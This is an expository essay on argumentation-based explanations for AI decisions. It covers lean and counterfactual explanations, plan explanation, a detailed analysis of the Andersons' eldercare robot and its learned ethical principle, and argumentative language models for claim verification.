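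*Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) compares dispute trees, built with assumption-based argumentation, with much shorter *lean explanations*. A lean explanation mentions only the options, the goals they meet and, where relevant, the preferences between goals. In the paper's example, someone wants a room in London that is cheap and near. The Imperial College halls are both, the John Howard Hotel is only near, and the Ritz is neither. The lean explanation for choosing the halls is the set {cheap, near}, and the lean explanation for why the John Howard does not meet every goal is {cheap}.

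The two forms differ more when no option meets every goal. Without the halls, the John Howard is the best choice because it meets every goal that any remaining option meets. Its lean explanation is a pair stating that it meets {near} and does not meet {cheap}. In the dispute tree, the opponent asks why a hotel that is not cheap should win when cheapness was one of the two goals, and the proponent replies that no other option is cheap either. This reply includes the rule the agent used to judge the options, which is missing from the lean explanation. Fan and Toni prove that the lean explanations for these rules can be obtained from the end points of the tree, so an agent can build the tree once and show the short version first.

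They also cover goals that differ in importance. The chosen option may miss a goal that a rival meets if it meets an equally or more important goal that the rival misses. The table of options and goals has no separate place for facts, so the coach's lateness is recorded as missing the goal of arriving on time, which the traveller ranks highest. The lean explanation for the train then gives a goal that counts against each rival. The train is more comfortable than the plane and, unlike the coach, arrives on time.

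This is close to how people answer such questions, but the lean explanation for a rejected option lists only the options that beat it. For the plane, that list is {train}, with no mention of comfort.

A rejected option has exactly one lean explanation, but a chosen option can have several. For the comfort lover, the agent could say that the train beats the coach because it arrives on time or because it is more comfortable, and the two explanations are equally short. For the thrifty traveller, only the arrival time explains the choice, because this traveller ranks the coach's economy above the train's comfort.

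An argument can have more than one dispute tree. For a winning argument, Fan and Toni choose a tree whose end points rest on as few assumptions as possible, and for a losing one they choose a tree that leaves as few objections as possible unanswered. They compare the sets of assumptions or objections by inclusion, so two trees can both qualify when neither set contains the other.

Two rival options can also both have winning trees. If the traveller had no preference between comfort and speed, Train and Plane would defeat each other. The proponent of the train could answer the plane by repeating the case for the train forever, and the tree would count as a win. The proponent of the plane could do the same. Fan and Toni's test checks only whether an argument can defend itself, and both of these can. The grounded extension is stricter and contains neither. When ties are possible, an agent should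 therefore show the tree for the chosen option together with a losing tree for each rival.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

An agent can shorten an explanation further by picking out the reasons that were sufficient or necessary for the outcome. In Borg and Bex's definitions, a set of arguments is *sufficient* for an accepted argument if its members are relevant to that argument, do not attack each other, and defend it against every attacker. An argument is *necessary* for an accepted argument if every set that contains the accepted argument and can defend itself also contains the necessary one. In the thrifty traveller example, Late is both sufficient and necessary for Train.

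Rejected arguments need different definitions. An argument is necessary for a rejection if deleting it from the graph would let the rejected argument in. A set is sufficient if accepting its members would keep the rejected argument out, either because one of them attacks it directly or because one of them does so through a chain that nothing else interrupts. Applied to the two travellers, the definitions give the following results:

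| Traveller | Rejected option | Sufficient alone | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | Coach | Late | Late |
| Thrifty | Plane | Train; Late; Coach | Train |
| Comfort lover | Coach | Late; Train; Plane | none |
| Comfort lover | Plane | Train | Train |

Both travellers need Train to explain why they are not flying. The thrifty traveller also gets two other sufficient reasons, Late and Coach, but neither is much use to her. Late counts because it removes the coach, which would otherwise have removed the train, and the train defeats the plane. Coach counts under the definition because accepting it would keep the plane out, even though she did not accept it. "You are not flying because the coach is cheaper" is therefore a sufficient reason, although she cannot use the coach. Restricting explanations to arguments in the extension excludes Coach but not Late, while requiring necessity excludes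 both.

The comfort lover's question about the coach has the opposite problem, because there are three sufficient reasons and no necessary one. If the coach were on time, the train would still defeat it, and if there were no train, the coach would still be late. An agent that reported only necessary reasons would have nothing to tell her, although more counted against the coach than in the thrifty traveller's case. Here the agent has to choose between Late and Train, since Plane is not in the extension. The two are not interchangeable, because only Late would still rule out the coach if she changed her mind about comfort.

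Choosing the smallest set is a poor way to break such ties. Borg and Bex distinguish sets that are minimal because no proper subset is sufficient from sets that are minimal because no other sufficient set has fewer members. In one of their graphs, the argument C alone defends the accepted argument, and so do E and G together. Both sets are minimal in the first sense, since neither contains the other, but only C is minimal in the second. An agent that always picked the smallest set would never mention E and G, even if the person asking would find them more relevant. Experiments are needed to find out, separately, how much detail people want.

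### What would have changed the choice

Asking why the traveller took the train rather than the plane is also asking what would have to be different for her to fly. The simplest test of a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have been the same without it. In *Beyond But-for Test*, Liu, Shao and Liao (2026) apply this "but-for" test to argument graphs by switching the status of one argument and recomputing the rest. If Late switches from accepted to rejected, the thrifty traveller's Coach becomes accepted and her Train becomes rejected, so she takes the train because the coach is late.

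The test fails for the comfort lover's question about the coach. Switching only Late or only Train changes nothing, because the other still defeats Coach. Switching both also has no effect. Train was the only argument keeping Plane out, so Plane comes in and defeats Coach.

Liu and colleagues fix the test by using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which lets the agent switch several arguments at once while keeping others, the *witnesses*, at their actual status. If Plane stays rejected, switching Late and Train together gets Coach accepted. Neither switch works alone, so the cause is the pair, and the agent can say it rejected the coach because it arrives late and because the train is more comfortable. The agent should add that either reason would have been enough, since "because A and B" usually suggests that both were needed.

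Their explanations are defined for accepted arguments, although the definition of a cause also covers rejected ones. They prove that if an accepted argument has attackers and attacks nothing itself, the method always finds a cause among the other accepted arguments, whereas the but-for test may find only the argument itself. When a graph contains cycles and has several acceptable outcomes, a switch counts if it changes the result in at least one of them. They leave a stricter standard for later work.

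None of these switches can represent a change of values. Making Late false shows what would happen if the coach were on time, but changing the status of one argument cannot show what would happen if the agent cared more about speed, because a new ordering of values changes which attacks succeed. Liu and colleagues also discuss a method by Alfano and colleagues that compares the actual outcome with the most similar other acceptable outcome of the same graph. That method does not help here because each of the six defeat graphs has only one acceptable outcome.

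The agent therefore has to vary the ordering of values and look for the smallest change that alters the choice. One way to measure a change is to count swaps between neighbouring values. A single swap of comfort and speed is enough to make both the thrifty traveller and the comfort lover fly.

A third traveller ranks comfort first, then economy, then speed. Comfort and speed are not adjacent in her ordering, so putting speed above comfort takes two swaps of adjacent values, which move either speed to the top or comfort to the bottom. "You would have flown if speed mattered most to you" and "you would have flown if comfort mattered least to you" are both true and describe equally small changes, but each suggests a bigger change in her preferences than the choice requires. "You would have flown if you preferred speed to comfort" covers every ordering under which she flies, without mentioning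 economy.

That answer still depends on the coach being late. If the coach were on time and she moved comfort to the bottom, economy would rank first and she would take the coach. The two explanations therefore have to differ, because she rejects flying over a preference she could reverse and the coach over a fact about the timetable. The smallest change that could lead her to take the coach is a change in the facts, and even that would not be enough under two of the three orderings that lead to the train.

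Sometimes the person asking has already seen the agent choose differently. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) studies why an agent's conclusions change over time. It uses quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks, in which arguments can support as well as attack each other and each has a numerical strength. The paper defines sufficient, necessary and counterfactual explanations for a change in how the arguments rank by strength. In the thrifty traveller's case, the agent might have booked the coach yesterday but choose differently today because the timetable changed overnight. Everything in favour of the coach still holds, so she needs to hear about the new argument, Late.

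### Explaining a whole plan

Taking the train is really a series of steps, such as buying a ticket, getting to the station and boarding, and she may ask about any of them. Mahesar (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, a paper written with Simon Parsons, gives four argument schemes for answering such questions:

- An action argument shows that the conditions for a step hold, so the agent can carry it out.
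- A state argument shows how a step brought about the present situation.
- A goal argument shows which goal a step achieves.
- A plan summary argument shows that the steps lead from the start to a state in which all the goals hold.

In one example, block A is on B and B is on C. The goal is to have C on A, and B on the table. The plan is to take A off B, take B off C, and put C on A. If a user asks about the first step, the action argument is that A is on B and nothing is on A, so the agent can pick it up. The user can challenge any premise with critical questions, and the explanation stays in the grounded extension only if the planning model supports none of the objections.

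These schemes add the steps and their order, which an argument like Train leaves out. They show that a plan works, but not that it is better than another. The plan summaries for the train and the plane would both succeed, and neither would include comfort or speed. The coach's summary would fail on the premise that all the goals hold at the end, because the coach arrives late.

An action argument also shows only that a step is possible. That is a weak answer to "why buy a ticket?", since many pointless steps are possible too. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, supply schemes that justify a step by showing that without it a goal would be out of reach or a later action would be impossible. For example, buying a ticket promotes none of the traveller's values, but without one she cannot board. They note that such an argument shows only that she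 must buy the ticket at some point, so it does not explain why she is buying it now.

Another of their schemes justifies an action by the value of doing it, regardless of the result. Comfort fits this scheme better than the original one, which ties a value to the state an action brings about. The train and the plane both get her to Paris, and her comfort depends on the journey.

Their example is a man on a station platform who can read a novel, read a student's thesis or go to a distant buffet. They point out that refreshment will matter less to him once he has had a drink, and duty may matter more after he has read the novel for a while. An agent explaining an earlier step in a plan therefore has to use the ordering of values that held when it took that step.

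To explain why an agent chose one plan over another, the arguments have to record what each plan gives up. *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues) constructs an argument for each plan that lists the goals it achieves and the norms (obligations and prohibitions) it follows or breaks. Every goal the plan misses and every norm it breaks attacks the plan, and these attacks succeed whatever the agent prefers. The agent's preferences apply to conflicts between the goals and norms themselves. A plan is acceptable only if each goal or norm it sacrifices is defeated by another, which the explanation can then give as the reason for the sacrifice.

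In their example, an agent wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. It cannot do the first two together, because submitting the report means going to the office. One plan achieves only the report. It fails because it gives up the certificate, and nothing in that plan conflicts with getting it. Three other plans achieve two goals each:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms broken |
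|---|---|---|
| Second | report, certificate | 1 |
| Third | report, certificate | 2 |
| Fourth | strike, certificate | 1 |

The agent has too few preferences to compare these plans by importance, so it counts the goals each plan achieves and the norms it breaks. The third plan drops out because it breaks an extra norm, and the second and fourth tie as best. If the agent carries out the second plan, it can truthfully say that the plan achieves two goals and breaks only one norm, but the same is true of the fourth. This reason therefore doesn't answer the contrastive question "why the report rather than the strike?" A faithful explanation has to include the fact that the agent had no reason to prefer either plan.

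## A worked case: the eldercare robot

The agents described so far ranked or weighed their values in ways that a modeller wrote by hand. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built an eldercare robot that compares its actions using an ethical principle, which a program learned from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions of this design, called a value-driven agent.

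The physical robot is a Nao, a small humanoid. It can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication, engage with the patient, warn a patient who does not comply, notify an overseer, or look for a task. It chooses among these actions about ten times a second.

Anderson and colleagues argue that an explicit principle can also justify what the robot does. But the principle is a list of numerical conditions, which would mean little to a patient who asks why the robot is warning her. In *Representation, justification, and explanation in a value-driven agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2020) therefore translated the robot's decisions into assumption-based argumentation, which builds arguments from rules and assumptions. They took their explanations from the resulting graph of arguments.

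### From perceptions to a matrix

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists the ten yes-or-no perceptions the robot starts from. Two concern the battery (low, fully charged) and three concern medication (time for a reminder, reminded, refused). The other five record whether the patient has been immobile for a long time, is engaged, has had no interaction, has been warned, and has ignored a warning.

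A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the perceptions, turns them into scores. Each action gets a score on each of seven duties, and the duties do the work that values did in earlier examples:

- honour commitments
- maintain readiness, which mostly means keeping the battery charged
- minimise harm to the patient
- maximise good to the patient
- minimise non-interaction
- respect the patient's autonomy
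- prevent persistent immobility

A score of 1 or 2 means that the action satisfies the duty to some extent or to a great extent, −1 or −2 means that it violates the duty to the same extents, and 0 means neither. A positive score for harm therefore means that the action helps to prevent harm. The table of scores is the *action matrix*. In the first situation that Liao and colleagues analyse, it looks like this:

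| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores fit a patient who has refused her medication after a reminder. Warning her or notifying the overseer helps prevent harm but intrudes on her autonomy, and notifying intrudes more than warning. Any other action by the robot leaves her at risk.

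### Ten clauses learned from cases

To compare two actions, the robot subtracts the second action's scores from the first's, which gives seven differences, one for each duty. The principle consists of ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference. Let w(d) be the difference on duty d and u(d) the minimum that clause u sets for it. The first action is preferable to the second if at least one clause u satisfies w(d) ≥ u(d) for all seven duties.

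Clause u7, for example, is (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0), with the duties in the order of the matrix. Scores run from −2 to 2, so no difference can fall below −4, and a minimum of −4 imposes no limit. The first action must do better than the second on harm by at least 1 and no worse on immobility. It may do worse by at most 1 on commitments and at most 2 on good, and the other duties do not matter. The table gives the whole principle in this form. If it does not list a duty for a clause, the first action must do at least as well as the second on that duty.

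| Clause | Must do better by at least | May do worse by up to | May do worse by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 2 on immobility | 1 on commitments, 2 on good | readiness, harm, interaction, autonomy |
| u2 | 1 on immobility | 1 on commitments, 2 on good | readiness, harm |
| u3 | 1 on autonomy | 3 on readiness, 1 on good | |
| u4 | 1 on good | 3 on readiness | |
| u5 | | 1 on readiness | |
| u6 | 1 on interaction | 3 on readiness, 1 on good, 1 on autonomy | |
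| u7 | 1 on harm | 1 on commitments, 2 on good | readiness, interaction, autonomy |
| u8 | 1 on commitments | 3 on readiness, 2 on good | interaction, autonomy |
| u9 | 3 on readiness | 2 on good | |
| u10 | 1 on harm | 1 on commitments, 1 on good, 1 on immobility | readiness, interaction, autonomy |

A program generated these clauses through a dialogue with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* describes the program as an analyser of ethical dilemmas. Each case consists of two actions and a judgement about which is preferable. The program uses inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples, to find clauses that cover every judgement and contradict none.

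No ranking of the duties would reproduce this principle, because whether readiness or good takes priority depends on the amounts. Under u4, one extra point of good to the patient makes up for a loss of up to three points of readiness. Under u9, three extra points of readiness make up for a loss of up to two points of good. Liao and colleagues regard the lack of a ranking as an advantage, because they doubt that moral values form a complete ranking. However, the robot therefore cannot truthfully explain itself by saying that it cares more about one duty than another.

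For the matrix above, the ten clauses produce a single ordering: warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Recomputing all fifteen pairs confirms it. In every pair, at least one clause favours one action and none favours the other. Liao and colleagues cite both u5 and u8 for the step from charge to engage, but only u5 applies, because u8 requires a gain on commitments and both actions score 0. This error does not affect the ordering.

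In another situation from Anderson and colleagues, the robot owes the patient a reminder. Reminding scores 1 on commitments and every other action scores −1. The robot chooses to remind the patient, and of the ten clauses, u8 alone puts reminding ahead of all five alternatives. Harm plays no part this time because every action scores 0 on it.

### The argument graph

Liao and colleagues build their arguments from two kinds of rule. With an *action rule*, if an action's consequences are assumed to be acceptable, it follows that the robot should do it. With a *principle rule*, it follows from a clause and the assumption that one action's consequences are acceptable that another action's consequences are not. This conclusion is the contrary of the assumption that the second action's consequences are acceptable, so it attacks every argument that relies on that assumption.

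They write action rules only for actions that satisfy at least one duty. Remind and engage satisfy none and drop out, which leaves four arguments for actions and six that compare them:

| Argument | Attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | | yes |
| Notify | | no |
| Seek task | | no |
| Charge | | no |
| Warn over notify (u5) | Notify; Notify over seek task; Notify over charge | yes |
| Warn over seek task (u7) | Seek task; Seek task over charge | yes |
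| Warn over charge (u7) | Charge | yes |
| Notify over seek task (u7) | Seek task; Seek task over charge | no |
| Notify over charge (u7) | Charge | no |
| Seek task over charge (u4) | Charge | no |

Nothing attacks the four arguments that rely on *warn*, so they are all in the grounded extension. Together they attack the other six, so no more arguments can be added and the computation ends.

In the example of the traveller who loved comfort, the agent removed the reasons for her choice when it deleted the failed attacks. In the robot's graph, an attack exists only where a clause supports it, and each attacking argument includes that clause.

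### Why warn, and why not charge

The argument for warning is in the extension because nothing attacks the assumption that warning has acceptable consequences. Liao and colleagues explain this by saying that preventing harm to degree 1 overrides the violations of good to the patient and of autonomy.

That tells the patient which duty took priority, but not why no other action could challenge warn. Liao and colleagues do not spell out the reason, but it follows from the clauses. Charge and seek task are both two points worse than warn on harm. Only u1 and u2 allow an action to do worse on harm, and both require it to prevent immobility, which no action does here. Notify does as well as warn on harm but is one point worse on autonomy. Every clause that allows a loss of autonomy requires a gain on some other duty, and notify gains on none. The robot could therefore tell the patient, "Everything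 else I could do would either leave you at greater risk or intrude on you more."

The explanation for not charging is the accepted argument that attacks Charge, Warn over charge (u7). In their verbal version, preventing harm to degree 1 is better than satisfying readiness to degree 1, even if it violates autonomy to degree 1. They add that warning and charging violate good to the patient equally, so this duty plays no role.

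The following check of this explanation is not in their paper. Subtracting the charge column of the matrix from the warn column gives (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0), which meets all the minimums of both u7 and u10. No other clause applies, and no clause favours charge. Their definition produces a principle rule for every clause that applies, so the graph should contain a second argument against charging, based on u10. Applied in full, the definition gives nine principle rules, but they list six. The missing ones are Warn over charge (u10), Notify over charge (u10) and Warn over notify (u3). Adding them does not change the choice of action.

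They do change the explanation. Both u7 and u10 rank warn above charge, so warn would stay ahead of charge if u7 were removed from the principle. But only u7 ranks warn above seek task. Warn minus seek task is (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0), and the loss of 2 on good is the most that u7 allows and more than u10 allows. Citing u7 therefore fully explains why the robot doesn't look for something useful to do, but only partly explains why it doesn't charge.

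The verbal version also leaves out that charging would contribute to harm. Warn scores two points better than charge on harm. One point comes from warning, which helps to prevent harm, and the other from charging, which violates the duty to minimise it. The clauses need a difference of only 1, so either point would have been enough. Someone told only that warning prevents harm would expect the principle to favour charging if the warning were useless. But if warn scored 0 on harm, it would still beat charge, because charging would still leave the patient at risk. A fuller answer is that warning her helps to prevent harm and charging would contribute to it, and that this matters more than a better charged battery.

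### Conflicting battery readings

The robot in its original form takes its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues consider a second situation in which the patient has again refused her medication after a reminder, and the sensors report that the battery is low, that it is fully charged, and that it is behaving abnormally. The robot cannot detect the contradiction by comparing actions, so they add a separate argument graph about what is true. "Low", "fully charged" and "not abnormal" are assumptions, and there are three rules:

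- If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
- If the battery is fully charged and not abnormal, it is not low.
- The battery is abnormal.

The two readings attack each other, but the attack on "low" also relies on the assumption that the battery is normal. The third rule has no conditions, so nothing can attack it, and it defeats that assumption. The robot therefore accepts "low" and rejects "fully charged". It computes its action matrix from the corrected perceptions, and an explanation can include why it trusted one reading over the other.

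Without the fault report, the two readings would attack each other on equal terms and the grounded extension would contain neither. Liao and colleagues count a situation as justified only if every assumption is either accepted or rejected, so the robot would have no justified situation from which to compute a matrix. The traveller had the same problem when the timetable contradicted the report of a strike. The preference for the low reading when the battery is faulty is sensible, but it comes from how the modellers wrote the rules.

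With the battery low, charge scores 2 on readiness, up from 1, and remind and engage drop from −1 to −2. Liao and colleagues state that the rules for comparing actions are otherwise the same as before, but their own clauses yield one more rule. Charge minus seek task is now (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which exactly meets u9. The reverse difference, (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), meets u4, which requires a gain of only 1 on good. By their definition neither action is preferable to the other, so the principle would give no reason to choose between them if they were the only options. Warn still comes first, so the tie doesn't affect the outcome.

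### The theorem

The robot sorts the six actions, using the principle to compare them in pairs, and performs the one ranked first. It does not use any of these graphs to decide. The graphs are computed separately, so they can faithfully explain the decision only if the two computations agree. Liao and colleagues offer a proof that they always do.

They call an action a *solution* if some ordering of the matrix under the principle puts it first. They prove that an action is a solution if and only if the argument for it belongs to some conflict-free set of arguments that can defend itself. If there is exactly one solution, the graph has exactly one reasonable outcome, the grounded extension, which contains the argument for that action.

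Suppose action a is a solution and an argument based on some action b attacks it. According to the proof, some clause also prefers a to b because a is first in the sorted list, so a can answer the attack. The argument for a and all such answers together form a set that defends itself. Conversely, if the argument for a belongs to a set that defends itself, no other action is strictly preferable to a, so a can come first in some ordering.

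Both directions have gaps, as the following calculations show. The calculations use the ten clauses but are not in the paper. The first gap arises because Liao and colleagues write action rules only for actions that satisfy a duty. They justify this by saying that the other actions are less preferable from the start, which holds in their two situations, where remind and engage come last. It fails when the robot can only charge or give the useless warning, which has scores of (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0). Charging satisfies one duty and warning satisfies none, so the graph contains an argument only for charging. But the robot would warn, because u7 and u10 rank warning above charging, so the justified action would differ from the chosen one. Writing an action rule for every action would close this gap, and Liao and colleagues already do so when no action satisfies any duty.

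### A circle of preferences

The second gap is harder to close. Consider three hypothetical actions with a score of 0 on every duty that the table leaves out:

| Action | Readiness | Harm | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A minus B is (0, −2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which meets u4, so A is preferable to B. B minus C is the same, so B is preferable to C. C minus A is (0, 4, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which meets u9, so C is preferable to A. None of the reverse comparisons meets any clause. B has only two more points of readiness than A, and u9 requires three. A has four fewer than C, and u4 allows a loss of at most three. The preferences form a cycle because the principle allows a loss of two points of readiness for one point of good, but not a loss of four for two.

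In the graph, an argument based on C attacks the argument for A. Only an argument based on B can counter it, but A is preferable to B, so the argument for A attacks the argument based on B. The same happens for B and C. No set containing an argument for any of the three can defend itself, so none of the actions is justified.

A robot that sorts the actions will still choose one. Suppose it goes through the list once, keeping the best action so far and replacing it whenever the next one is preferable. If the list runs A, B, C, it keeps A over B and then replaces A with C. If the list runs B, C, A, it ends with A, and if it runs C, A, B, it ends with B. It always ends with whichever of the three comes last. The real reason for its choice would be the order in which a programmer happened to list the actions, so no explanation based on duties could be faithful.

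Whether this refutes the theorem depends on what counts as an ordering. Liao and colleagues write their example as a chain in which each action is preferable to the next. If an ordering requires only that, then A, B, C is an ordering, and so are B, C, A and C, A, B. All three actions are then solutions, none of them is justified, and the theorem is false. But the proof assumes that the first action is preferable to every other, which a chain guarantees only if preferences are transitive. If an ordering must meet this condition, none of the three actions is a solution, and the circle is not a counterexample. The theorem then applies only to solutions, though, and the robot can act without one.

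Ties can cause a similar problem with more ordinary scores. For example, three actions might differ only in readiness, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. Clause u5 ignores a loss of one point, so each action ties with its neighbour, but the third is preferable to the first. A sort that compares only neighbours could leave the worst of the three at the top. The graph would not justify that action, because the third attacks it and nothing counters the attack.

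Liao and colleagues first presented the theorem in 2019. The abstract of the 2020 journal article repeats the claim that justified actions correspond to the agent's solutions, without a condition that excludes circles. One repair is to add the missing condition that the first action in an ordering is at least as preferable as every other. The robot could then check this condition before it acts and report when no action meets it.

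The circle may never arise in practice. None of the three published matrices contains one, and every action in them scores either 1 or −1 on good to the patient, whereas B needs a 0. A and C are plausible, though. When the battery is low, charge has the same scores as C except on harm, and changing the harm scores of all three actions by the same amount preserves the circle. After that change, seek task would match A if its readiness score were one point lower. Even a complete circle would matter only if no action outside it beat all three.

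The robot's designers could check whether circles or misleading ties occur among the top actions. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 combinations, many of them impossible, so a program with access to the decision tree could quickly compute the matrix for each one and look for both.

### The decision tree and the training cases

Every explanation in this account starts from the action matrix. Only an argument that another action does better can attack the assumption that an action's consequences are acceptable, and no argument can attack the scores. If the patient asks "why do you think I will come to harm?", the robot can only answer that the decision tree gave warning a 1 and charging a −1. None of the ten perceptions records why she refused. She might have already taken the tablet, or it might make her ill, and an explanation built on the same scores would be equally fluent in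 either case. Liao and colleagues apply argumentation to perceptions, which covers faulty sensors, but not to the step from perceptions to scores.

The explanations also take the ten clauses as given. The answer to "Why does preventing harm matter more than my autonomy?" leads back to u7, which exists because of the cases the ethicists judged. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not represented the link between the principle and those cases, and expect that doing so would help explain the robot's choices. A patient could then hear about a similar case and what the ethicists decided, instead of a list of minimums.

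That link would also show which parts of a clause reflect a judgement. The learning program has to fit the cases it receives, but this doesn't ensure that preferences are consistent across three actions. The principle supports both charging a low battery over seeking a task and the reverse, so if the reverse of each judgement counted as a negative example, no ethicist can have ruled on that comparison. The clauses that produce the circle may likewise come from individually reasonable judgements extended to a combination nobody considered.

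The best evidence for principles of this kind comes from what the Andersons call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas in four domains, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's. About 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the system had trained on, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project. The team was still developing the eldercare robot's principle at the time, so the 88 per cent figure may not apply to its ten clauses.

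## When a language model writes the arguments

The eldercare robot can weigh only the ten perceptions, seven duties and table of scores that its designers gave it. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, can write arguments about almost any question without this preparation. But the reasons it writes may not be the ones behind its answer, and it may answer differently if asked again. Since 2024, researchers working with Francesca Toni at Imperial College London have therefore used the language model only to write the arguments and score each one, and a fixed formula to compute the decision.

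### Degrees of strength

These systems use a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, which has four parts, ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩:

- A is a finite set of arguments.
- R⁻ is the set of attacks between them.
- R⁺ is the set of supports. No argument both attacks and supports the same argument.
- τ gives each argument a *base score* from 0 to 1, its strength before counting its supporters and attackers.

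A formula then computes a final strength for each argument, also from 0 to 1. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a formula called DF-QuAD. Their graphs are trees with the claim in question at the root, so the computation starts at the outermost arguments and works inwards. For an argument with base score v₀, it has three steps:

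1. Combine the strengths v₁, v₂, … of the attackers into one number, vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, or 0 if there are none.
2. Combine the strengths of the supporters into vₛ in the same way.
3. If vₛ = vₐ, the strength is v₀. If vₛ is larger, it is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ). If vₐ is larger, it is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the supporter drops to 0.5, the attacker is stronger and the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true if its strength is above 0.5, so the verdict changes from true to false.

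Another common formula, *quadratic energy*, adds strengths instead of multiplying them. Let E be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers', and let h(x) = x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. The claim's strength is then v₀ + (1 − v₀)h(E) − v₀h(−E). The table gives the results of both formulas for a claim with a base score of 0.5.

| Supporters | Attacker | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
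|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.519 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.519 |

In the third row, a second supporter makes the claim true again. That is reasonable if the supporter adds a new reason, but if it only restates the first one, the formula counts the same reason twice. In the last row, the two formulas produce opposite results on the same graph, so an explanation is incomplete unless it includes the formula used.

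This method always gives an answer, whereas the grounded extension was empty when the traveller had no preference. If the supporter and the attacker are equally strong, the claim's strength stays at 0.5. The verdict is then false, but only because of the convention that a claim needs a strength above 0.5 to count as true.

### Argumentative language models

Freedman and colleagues call their systems *argumentative language models* and apply them to claim verification, which means deciding whether a statement is true. They first prompt the language model for a short argument supporting the claim and another attacking it, with "N/A" as the answer where it has no convincing argument. They then prompt it for its confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument makes a compelling case. DF-QuAD then computes the verdict. In a deeper version, each of the two arguments has its own supporting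 and attacking arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral answers "false" both when asked directly and when it reasons step by step. When it generates arguments instead, it produces one for the claim (his works were controversial), with a score of 0.85, and one against it (there are no precise historical records), with a score of 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75, so it is judged true.

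Starting from 0.5, however, the two arguments would raise the claim's score only to 0.575, not 0.75. To reach 0.75, the claim needs a base score of about 0.71, which is the model's confidence in the claim before it considers any arguments. Freedman and colleagues tested both a neutral base score of 0.5 and one estimated by the model.

The experiments used 500 claims from each of three sources: a collection of common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that take several steps to answer (StrategyClaim) and medical exam questions (MedClaim). Half of the claims in each set were true, so guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models, where each graph has one supporter and one attacker. The last column is the average over all 22 pairings of model and dataset in the paper, calculated here from the published figures.

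| Method | TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | MedClaim, GPT-4o | Average of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Confidence score for the claim | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
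| Arguments, model scores the claim | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and also provides an explanation that determines the verdict. This is a fair conclusion for the version in which the model scores the claim, but that version is hardly more accurate than the confidence score alone (0.667 against 0.664 before rounding). When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy falls by more than five points. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the confidence score, which is given without reasons. A claim that starts at 0.9 is still judged true unless the attack exceeds the support by at least 0.44, so an explanation that listed only the two arguments would usually omit the factor that most affected the verdict.

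Better scoring methods have not solved this so far. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of estimating the scores and finds that asking the model for a number works better than considerably more complex methods.

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) repeated the comparison with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on six collections of debates. The model had to predict an outcome, such as which side won or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. It was right 74.4 per cent of the time when it answered directly, compared with 65.7 per cent when used as an argumentative language model, or 64.6 per cent with deeper graphs.

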